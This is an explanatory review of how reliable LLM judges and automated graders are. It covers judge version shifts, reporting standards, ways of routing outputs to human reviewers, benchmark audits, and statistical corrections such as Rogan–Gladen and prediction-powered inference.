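A reviewer who has learned how a judge grades may have to relearn it when the judge changes. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them well. In January, the judge passes 95% of good answers and fails 90% of bad ones, so it passes 665 + 30 = 695 answers and the system scores 69.5%. In June, the provider updates the judge, which now passes 85% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. The same 1,000 answers now get 595 + 15 = 610 passes, or 61.0%. Anyone who sees only the scores will conclude that the system has become worse. If the system had instead improved to 800 good answers, the June judge would have scored it 69.0%, and the scores would not have shown the improvement.

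*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, calls this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. It tested eight judges on four datasets with human or reference labels. Four were Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. On the three datasets where judges chose between two answers, the researchers compared each judge with the next larger or later model in its family, which gave 18 comparisons.

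Only two of the 18 upgrades improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests. Both were the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the MiniMax updates changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on any of the three datasets. Going from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest raised accuracy on LLMBar to 67.8%, but accuracy on PandaLM, a broader set, went from 77.9% to 76.9%. No judge was best on every dataset.

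Better judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but it still changed some of their verdicts. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32.0% of LLMBar pairs when the order was swapped, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 14.7%. The study covers only two model families, and judges with similar accuracy may make different mistakes.

The software around a judge can also change a score. In one of the study's experiments, two judges debated each verdict, and if the software couldn't read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers had not logged how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent benefit of debate was real. They recommend keeping raw replies and reporting how many the software could read.

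In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish three ways a new version of a judge model can change scores. It may mark everything more harshly or leniently, rank outputs differently, or stop distinguishing between them. They tested three pairs of successive open models on machine-learning research proposals, with the prompt unchanged. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which contradicts the common assumption that newer judges are stricter.

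The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was more serious. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, compared with about 70% if the selection had been random. The model still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so a reviewer reading a few of them would have seen nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores in the new version but had no effect on the old one. Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 grading calls on known examples before switching to a new version. Recalibration can correct a uniform shift in severity, but it can't recover differences that no longer appear in the scores.

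In Sunkavalli's essay study, all five changes of model version shifted the marks, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that changed versions between two year groups could have reported a large decline that never happened. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. This check requires the evaluator to keep the old grades, because the old model may become unavailable, as one of the 12 models did partway through the study.

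Recording the model's name may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment in May and June 2026 with the same dated version of GPT-4o as the judge. It found a strong effect in May and none in any of eight June runs, and it attributes the difference to a silent update. This is a single case, and the researchers inferred the update from the results. An evaluator can also change a judge's severity without changing the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated this by changing the opening of a scoring prompt from "a strict evaluator" to "an exacting, skeptical evaluator", with the same model and scale.

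### What STREAM asks evaluators to disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria. For each one, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for complete reporting. Seven of the criteria concern the grading of tests that aren't multiple choice.

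| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric or answer key | How it was developed and by whom | Quality checks and treatment of ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number of graders and how they were recruited |
| Human grading process | Instructions and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer and how they settled disagreements |
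| Human agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic such as kappa |
| Automated grader | The underlying model | Any fine-tuning or other changes |
| Automated grading process | Rubric, instructions and how the grader judged answers | An example prompt, and how repeated grades were combined |
| Check on the automated grader | Whether anyone compared it with human experts or another automated grader | The level of agreement and how much of the test the comparison covered |

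An evaluator who didn't check the automated grader can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. Evaluators may redact the example prompt, and they may withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent body that confirms this in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses how an evaluation is reported, not the evaluation itself, so a badly flawed test can meet the standard. STREAM is useful because it lets outsiders see some of the flaws. For instance, a reader who learns that nobody compared the automated grader with people knows to treat the score with caution.

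Full disclosure under STREAM can still leave a grader's severity unknown, because the standard accepts a correlation as evidence of agreement, and correlations don't reveal differences in severity. STREAM's model answer reports a correlation of about 0.8. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, despite the 219-point gap between the harshest and the most lenient. A gap that large could decide whether a model appears to cross a danger threshold.

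STREAM also doesn't specifically cover whether the experts who checked the automated grader had already seen its grades, which could inflate their agreement with it. A name such as "GPT-4o" meets STREAM's minimum for identifying the grader, although scores can change between versions with the same name. The standard requires only one example question with a sample answer, which helps a reader understand the test but is far too little to show where the grader goes wrong.

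## Deciding which outputs a person should check

Suppose an LLM judge has graded 10,000 outputs and reviewers have time to check about 500. A routing rule determines which outputs go to a person. Four rules are common, and each leaves different errors unchecked.

| Routing rule | What a person checks | What mostly goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Outputs drawn by chance, whatever their grade | Most individual failures, if failures are rare |
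| Low confidence | Verdicts whose confidence is below a threshold | Errors that the judge makes confidently |
| Disagreement | Outputs on which two or more judges differ | Errors that the judges share |
| Flags only | Outputs that the grader failed | Bad outputs that the grader passed |

To route outputs by confidence, the evaluator needs a measure of the judge's confidence. Some judges give a probability with each verdict. With others, the evaluator runs the judge several times on the same output and counts how often the verdicts agree. Routing by disagreement requires a second judge for every output. Routing by flags needs no extra step, because the grader has already marked the outputs it failed.

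### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 outputs are failures, and the grader flags 90% of them and 5% of the good outputs. It flags 45 failures and about 498 good outputs (5% of 9,950), or about 543 outputs in total. Only about 8% of the flagged outputs are failures. The other five failures are among the 9,457 unflagged outputs, which nobody reads.

Checking flagged outputs still finds failures much faster than random sampling, since a random sample of 543 outputs would contain fewer than three failures on average. But reviewers in this example have to dismiss 11 false alarms for every failure they confirm, and people are more likely to miss failures when failures are rare in the queue.

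If the grader caught all 50 failures, the precision of its flags would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% instead would raise precision to 15%.

False alarms also dominate the reported failure rate, which here would be 5.4% instead of 0.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for the relative error in such a rate when failures are rare:

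f/θ − (1 − r + f),

where f is the false-alarm rate, θ is the true failure rate and r is the share of failures the grader catches. In the example this is 0.05/0.005 − (1 − 0.9 + 0.05) = 9.85, so the reported rate is almost 11 times the true one. The false alarms contribute 10 to this figure, and the missed failures subtract only 0.1.

### How MagicSchool reduced false alarms

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, had this problem. It uses 21 automated evaluators, each an LLM judge that looks for one kind of failure, such as a mishandled sign of distress or a mathematical error. Analysts review the flags and decide whether a product needs to change. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that the system flagged 140,000 failures in six months and that a second LLM judge did not corroborate 94% of them. An upgrade to a judge's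 model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate before they could rule out a real decline.

The company began running most of the judges up to five times on each output, and flagged the output only if every run failed it. The runs stopped at the first passing verdict, so most outputs needed little more than one. Staff also chose the best judge model for each kind of failure and softened the rubrics so that only clear, substantial failures counted. For example, under the old rubric for excessive praise, a response could fail for three praising phrases in a short passage. Now it fails only if there are at least five and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

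The team compared the old and new systems on 2,482 AI responses to synthetic prompts designed to be difficult. The old system raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real (0.6%). The new one raised 88, of which 43 were real (48.9%).

The improvement was uneven across judges. The two that check for malformed and cut-off responses raised 30 of the 43 real flags and no false ones. The other 19 raised 58 flags, of which only 13 (22%) were real. The before-and-after comparison is also imperfect, because the team dismissed many of the old flags with fixed rules but checked all the new ones by hand, and it tuned the new system on the same 2,482 responses.

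Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, but their records suggest that changing the rubrics mattered most. In an early trial with unchanged rubrics, going from one run to three cut the flags from three of the judges by about 40%. If each run had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, requiring three in a row would have cut false alarms by more than 99%. Most of the judges' false alarms therefore recurred from run to run, so repetition couldn't remove them.

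Requiring unanimity across all five runs can also cause a judge to miss real failures. If a judge catches a failure in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will catch that failure in all five only 33% of the time. To check for this, the team wrote 570 synthetic failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The new system caught all of them, whereas some of the old judges had caught as few as 73%.

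This check shows only that the system still catches blatant failures. The team made every case unmistakable and dropped borderline ones. For most categories, it also dropped cases on which LLM judges and human reviewers disagreed, which removed the failures that are hardest for LLM judges. Nobody labelled the 2,410 benchmark responses that the new system left unflagged, so the share of real failures it catches is unknown. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the risk of missed failures because the flags only guide product decisions, and they say the unanimity rule would not suit moderation of live conversations.

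### Sending uncertain verdicts to a person

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested a judge that defers when it is unsure. The model, Qwen 2.5-72B, graded students' answers to science questions rather than AI outputs. It graded each answer 10 times and left it for a person if too few runs agreed. The researchers then raised the required level of agreement.

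| Possible grades | Required agreement | Answers graded by the judge | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two | Lowest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | Highest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | Lowest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | Highest | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With two possible grades, the strictest rule would send 1,260 more answers out of every 10,000 to a person. The judge would have graded about 600 of these (48%) wrongly, roughly double its error rate under the loosest rule. Inconsistent verdicts are therefore a useful sign of error. But the judge would still grade about 1,620 other answers wrongly.

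The rule was much less useful with five possible grades. The judge was wrong on 47% of the additional answers it deferred, compared with 41% of all the answers it had graded under the loosest rule, so a reviewer would have found almost as many errors by choosing answers at random.

An evaluator can use a calibration set to decide when a judge should defer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a procedure for judges that grade factual answers:

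1. Have the judge grade a set of answers whose correct grades are known, and measure its uncertainty on each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts the judge would keep and how many of them are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, usually with 95% confidence.
4. Choose the threshold that keeps the most verdicts while this limit stays below the maximum acceptable error rate.

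If the judge would keep 300 verdicts at a given threshold and six are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the upper limit on the true rate is about 3.9%. The threshold would therefore satisfy a maximum error rate of 4% but not 3%. In Badshah and colleagues' system, an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again. The system is designed to send only the answers that remain unsettled to a person, but the study excluded those answers instead of having people grade them.

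The guarantee holds only if new outputs resemble the calibration set, and trying many thresholds on the same data weakens it unless the evaluator corrects for this. It also offers little protection when failures are rare. If 50 of 10,000 outputs are failures, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 0.5% and meets a 1% limit. The evaluator therefore also needs a limit on the share of failures missed.

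Confidence routing misses errors that a judge makes confidently. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on legal questions with no correct option listed. The model still chose an option for 60% of the questions, with an average stated confidence of 91%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that LLM judges assessing prose without a reference answer performed close to chance but were still confident.

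Sending uncertain verdicts to a second automated judge helped only a little when Rao and Callison-Burch tried it with the classifier Jev. On six of their seven sets of texts, a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 57% to 70% of the time, where 50% would be chance. On the seventh set, of learners' essays, it did so 49% of the time. Passing Jev's least confident verdicts to one of three lower-priced LLM judges raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The routing rule never passed on Jev's most confident errors, and the LLMs made almost all of the same errors anyway.

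### Sending disagreements to a person

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured what disagreement between judges reveals and what it misses. GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim in the answers against European clinical guidelines. The checker flagged 606 claims, counting repeats, and 284 of them (47%) did contradict the guidelines. Most of the other flags were the checker's mistakes.

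To look for errors the checker had missed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 300 of the claims the checker had accepted. It disputed 11. A practising physician then reviewed those 11 and 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27%), compared with two of the 89 undisputed ones (2.2%).

A reviewer with time to check only a few accepted claims should start with those the judges disagreed on. But the judges agreed on far more claims than they disputed, and the results, scaled up to all 300, suggest about six or seven errors where they agreed and three where they disagreed. Sending only the disputed claims to a person would have missed roughly two-thirds of the errors.

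These estimates are based on only five errors. The checker's overall miss rate was 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That rate would mean about 450 errors across all 14,274 accepted claims, but the true number could be anywhere from about 95 to 960. The second judge was the same model that wrote the answers, so it may have been more likely than an unrelated judge to accept their mistakes.

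Masimov and colleagues also ran the process three times. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors they had confirmed, while the three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Only about 12% of the errors caught were flagged in all three runs, so a rule requiring unanimity, like MagicSchool's, would have discarded most of them. The comparison isn't exact, because each run generated new answers and some errors may not have occurred in every run. Still, an evaluator who wants to miss as few failures as possible should review an output if any run flags it, and accept more false alarms.

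### Showing reviewers only an excerpt

Reviewers can cover more outputs if they read only part of each. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested this on 153 tasks in which an AI agent analysed a dataset and reported a single number. A code-based grader compared the agent's answer with the correct one, and an LLM judge regraded the answers that the code had failed. A person then judged an excerpt of up to 100 characters from each output before reading the full transcript and choosing a final label.

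The judgement based on the excerpt matched the final label in 136 cases, or 89%. Excerpts confirmed wrong answers more reliably than right ones. Some contained text from the agent's interface or part of its reasoning, which made the final answer hard to find.

The automated graders did better than the excerpts. Together they passed 70 of the 72 answers whose final label was correct and failed all 81 labelled wrong. If the reviewer had overruled them based on the excerpts alone, the grades would have been less accurate. Excerpts are more useful for deciding which transcripts to read in full. Excerpts also rarely explain an error. In one task the agent gave a p-value of 0.006 instead of 0.012 because it had run a one-sided test instead of a two-sided one, and a reviewer could learn this only from the transcript.

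One person assigned all the labels and could see the automated grades while judging the excerpts, so anchoring may have inflated both results. Checking a single number is also much easier than most grading, and an excerpt is probably less informative when quality depends on the whole output.

### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of coding tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit examined the tasks and tests themselves, because a broken task makes the code-based grader give wrong verdicts.

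An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests, explored each project's code and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times for each task. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They used the independent-first method, forming a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the machine's analysis.

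The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. The filter's precision was therefore 70% or 87%, depending on whose labels are correct.

The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agents' review. One likely reason is that the agents studied failed attempts, which reveal overly strict tests more readily than weak ones because weak tests let solutions pass.

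The reviewers also worked from different evidence. The agents studied the surrounding code, which may clarify an instruction that looks incomplete. If the engineers relied mainly on the problem statement, they may have judged some sound tasks to be broken. The researcher saw the agents' conclusions before deciding and may have been anchored by them. Five people are also likely to notice more faults than one, and the engineers more often found several problems in the same task.

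OpenAI interprets the agents' review as conservative. It says "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, but it doesn't explain why 37 of the 286 tasks were left out of the engineers' total. The engineers may have been too severe, but the audit can't show this because they reviewed only flagged tasks. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers call an ordinary task broken.

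The two reviews also did not always agree on what was wrong. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' problem categories in 74% of cases. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports a test of AI auditors on known benchmark defects. Counting a defect as found whenever an auditor flagged the task, whatever the reason for the flag, overstated the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points.

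### What the 445 unflagged tasks may contain

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. That estimate is based on counting all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed them. If one in ten were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark.

Later work suggests that the filter missed some problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Even if these included all 286 that OpenAI's filter had flagged, at least 194 of the 445 unflagged tasks needed changes. Some of the 194 may not have been broken by OpenAI's definition, because the revision also dealt with other problems, such as instructions that gave away much of the reference solution. These make a task too easy but don't cause correct solutions to fail.

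According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, people have publicly reported problems with 119 of the 731 tasks. Comparing those reports with OpenAI's flags would show how many of these problem tasks the filter missed. But outsiders can't make the comparison because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI didn't publish its label for each task.

OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar gap because it covered only the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve. It found tests that rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. Reviewing the tasks a model fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it misses tests so weak that wrong solutions pass, because those tasks appear to be solved and never reach a reviewer. Human review of every task isn't a complete safeguard either. Three annotators had rated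 each task before OpenAI included it in the benchmark, and they still missed these overly strict tests.

### Sampling the outputs that the grader passed

An evaluator who reviews only flagged outputs can measure the precision of the flags but can't tell how many failures the grader missed. In the example of 10,000 outputs, the reviewers would confirm the same 45 failures whether the unflagged outputs contained five more or 500. Low confidence and disagreement between judges can point to some of the missed failures, but only a random sample gives every unflagged output a chance of review, including those that all the judges passed with high confidence.

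Missed cases can bias a result more than false positives do, even when flags look unreliable. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an audit of AI labels on 650 LinkedIn records found 73 missed cases and 14 false positives. The missed cases accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the final result (90% interval 57% to 99%), so the next round of checking went to unflagged records.

A random sample won't find most rare failures. If five of the 9,457 unflagged outputs are bad, a sample of 300 has only a 15% chance of including one or more of them. If the reviewers find none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged outputs are bad. That allows for up to 95 missed failures, twice as many as the grader caught. The sample is much better at showing when the grader has missed a large number of failures. If the grader had passed 200 bad outputs, the sample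 would contain about six of them on average and would almost certainly include at least one.

Problems in SWE-Bench Pro are common enough that even a small sample of the unflagged tasks would have been informative. Reviewing 50 of the 445 would have added about 17% to the engineers' work. If they had found no broken tasks, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that at most about 26 of the 445 were broken. Finding five would have suggested that about 45 were broken. Such a sample works best if the evaluator mixes it with the flagged items and doesn't tell reviewers which are which, so that they apply the same standard to both.

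An evaluator can concentrate on the most suspicious unflagged outputs, as long as every other output also has a known chance of being selected. Masimov and colleagues had their physician review all the disputed claims but only some of the undisputed ones, which made better use of the limited review time. They then weighted the two groups by their true sizes and estimated a miss rate of 3.2%. Without the weights, the five errors in 100 claims would have given an estimate of 5%.

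## Correcting automated scores with a human-graded sample

Reviewers can grade a sample of a large evaluation to estimate how far off the overall score is, even though they can't find every wrong grade. The evaluator can then correct the score without changing any individual verdict. An output that the judge wrongly passed stays passed but no longer inflates the reported pass rate.

### Working back from the observed pass rate

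Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the best-known correction in 1978, for medical screening tests that miss some cases and flag some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

A judge's passes consist of good outputs that it rightly passes and bad outputs that it wrongly passes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

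Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 outputs. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.70, so it passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. The corrected rate is

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65 = 46.2%.

If 462 outputs are good and 538 are bad, the judge passes about 438 of the good ones and 162 of the bad ones, or 600 in total.

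The same judge can also score a system too low. A system with a true rate of 90% would get 88.5%, because it has few bad outputs for the judge to wrongly pass and many good ones to wrongly reject. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 86%, so this judge scores systems below that rate too high and systems above it too low.

The correction can also give impossible results. If the judge had passed only 25% of outputs, the formula would give −8%, because a judge that passes 30% of bad outputs should pass at least 30% of any set. A result like this may be due to chance, or the estimated error rates may not apply to these outputs.

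### Why a weak judge hides differences

Statisticians call the denominator of the formula Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two systems, the observed gap between the systems is J times the true gap. With a J of 0.65, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.5. The lenient judges of programming feedback shrank a 30-point gap to about six because their J was about 0.21.

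Dividing by J restores the gap on average, but it also magnifies the random error. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / J².

Here θ is the true rate, p is the observed rate, s₁ is sensitivity and s₀ is specificity. The number of outputs graded only by the judge is n, and the calibration set contains m₁ good outputs and m₀ bad ones. The first term reflects random variation in which outputs the judge graded, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

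Suppose people and the judge both grade another 200 outputs, drawn at random from the same system. The corrected rate of 46.2% then has a 95% margin of error of about 9.1 points. With a weaker judge (sensitivity 0.75, specificity 0.60), J falls to 0.35 and the margin grows to about 20 points.

The uncorrected score has a much narrower interval, 57% to 63%, but it is far from the true rate. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

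Significance tests on an LLM judge's raw scores can give false positives even when the judge agrees well with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that for many agreement measures the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one case in the paper, a judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a difference that didn't exist. A significance test allows for random error but not for a judge's consistent bias, and with enough outputs even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

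### Correcting by the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) calculates the average difference between the human and automated grades in the calibration set and adds it to the judge's average on the remaining outputs. It doesn't use the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so it also works for marks out of 10, whereas the basic Rogan–Gladen formula needs pass/fail grades.

Suppose people pass 94 of the 200 calibration outputs, or 47%. The judge passes 89 of those 94 and 35 of the 106 that people failed, for a total of 124, or 62%. The judge's pass rate is 15 points too high on this sample, so PPI lowers its 60% pass rate on the other outputs to 45%.

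PPI++, a refinement of PPI, adjusts how much the judge's grades count. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives algebra that makes the methods easy to compare. Each of them calculates

human rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate in the sample).

In this example, the judge passed 60% of the other outputs and 62% of the sample. This suggests the sample was slightly better than the rest, so the 47% should be lowered. The methods differ only in the weight, w, that they give to this two-point difference.

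| Method | Weight w | Estimate | Typical margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels only | 0 | 47.0% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.54 | 45.9% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 45.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.62 | 43.8% | ±9.1 points |

The margins come from applying the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the judge's true error rates. Rogan–Gladen uses a weight of 1/J, so when the judge is weaker, the method gives more weight to a difference that may be due to chance.

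PPI++ chooses the weight that minimises the variance of the estimate. In the sample, people passed 72% of the outputs that the judge passed and 7% of those it failed, a gap of 65 percentage points. PPI++ multiplies this gap by the share of all outputs that only the judge graded (1,000 of 1,200), which gives a weight of 0.54. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's, the weight would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the human average.

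Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge. They also prove that for pass/fail grades no other standard method improves on PPI++ when the calibration set is a random sample.

### How many human labels a judge saves

In the example above, the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction. The 200 human labels alone give a margin of 6.9 points, compared with 9.1 after the correction. PPI++ reduces the margin to 5.5 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 315 of them, so the judge saves about 115 labels.

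Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of outputs, an evaluator would still need about 215 human labels with PPI++ and 490 with Rogan–Gladen to get an interval 10 points wide from end to end, compared with about 380 without the judge. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for Rogan–Gladen, but the corrected pass rate in that example is zero, so the interval can extend only upwards. Pass rates near the middle of the scale need more labels.

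How much PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed depends on the squared correlation between the judge's grades and people's. With unlimited automated grades, a squared correlation of 0.44, as in the example, reduces the number by 44%. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

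Many judges are not accurate enough on close comparisons for the Rogan–Gladen correction to improve on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two AI responses, and human labels alone gave a more precise estimate in every case. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest to making the correction worthwhile. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. When half of a system's outputs are good, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both for the correction to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

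Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena data, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They had 414 to 494 human votes for each pair and used a random 10% for calibration. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, a width that is almost useless for a rate between 0% and 100%.

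PPI++ was clearly the best of these corrections, but it seems to have saved few human labels, if any. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. Neither judge agreed with the voters closely enough to add much information.

A judge may also be no more accurate than the system it grades, especially for the most capable systems. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that if the two are equally accurate, these corrections can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

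### Limiting the judge's plausible error rates

With only a few dozen human labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, ask whether limits on those rates can make the corrected score more accurate. Their method has three steps:

1. Count how often the judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms in the human-graded sample.
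2. Turn each count into a range of plausible rates. If the judge caught 8 of 10 failures, the range for its true catch rate is about 60% to 88%.
3. Find the failure rate and judge error rates that best explain all the human and automated grades, with the judge's error rates confined to their ranges.

The ranges are 75% credible intervals, so each has a 75% chance of containing the true rate, given the data and a neutral starting assumption. They narrow with more labels. An evaluator who has evidence about the judge from earlier work could use it to set the limits instead.

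On data about toxic comments and unsafe AI responses, this method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly the improvement expected from adding 10% more human labels. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce, roughly equivalent to adding 40% more labels.

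The method gains this precision by allowing some bias. If the judge's true error rate lies outside the range, the estimate will be consistently too high or too low. Adding labels does not remove this bias if the limits stay fixed, so with enough labels a method without limits does better. When failures are rare, a wrong limit on false alarms biases the estimate most. Shen and colleagues prove their results only for fixed values of the judge's error rates, so the evidence for the ranges they recommend comes from experiments.

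### Reusing a calibration set for another model

An evaluator who tests a new model every month would prefer not to collect new human labels each time. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI needs the judge's average error to stay the same, which is much less likely.

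Suppose a new model has a true pass rate of 75%, and the judge in the running example grades it with the same error rates as before. The judge passes 78.75% of the outputs, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 75%. The judge overestimated the old model's pass rate by 13.8 points, and subtracting that from 78.75% gives 64.9%, about 10 points too low. The overestimate is smaller for the new model because it produces fewer bad outputs for the judge to pass by mistake.

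PPI and PPI++ therefore generally need labels for each new model. Fiedler shows that adjusting PPI++ to use another model's calibration set turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula and removes its advantage in precision.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can exaggerate a false difference between models if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose models A and B are both right half the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. A's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity is 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. The judge therefore passes 67.5% of A's answers and 62.5% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both scores with B's error rates, B gets the right score of 50%, but A gets 57.7%. The correction increases A's false lead from five points to nearly eight.

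In general, A's corrected score will be wrong by

[true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / J,

where each difference is A's figure minus B's, and J is B's. A weak judge makes the error larger because J is in the denominator.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, using answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final choice, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. An answer key supplied the true scores. A third of the questions formed the calibration set. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

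| Method | Mathematics (true lead: 0.3) | Biology (true lead: 4.8) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

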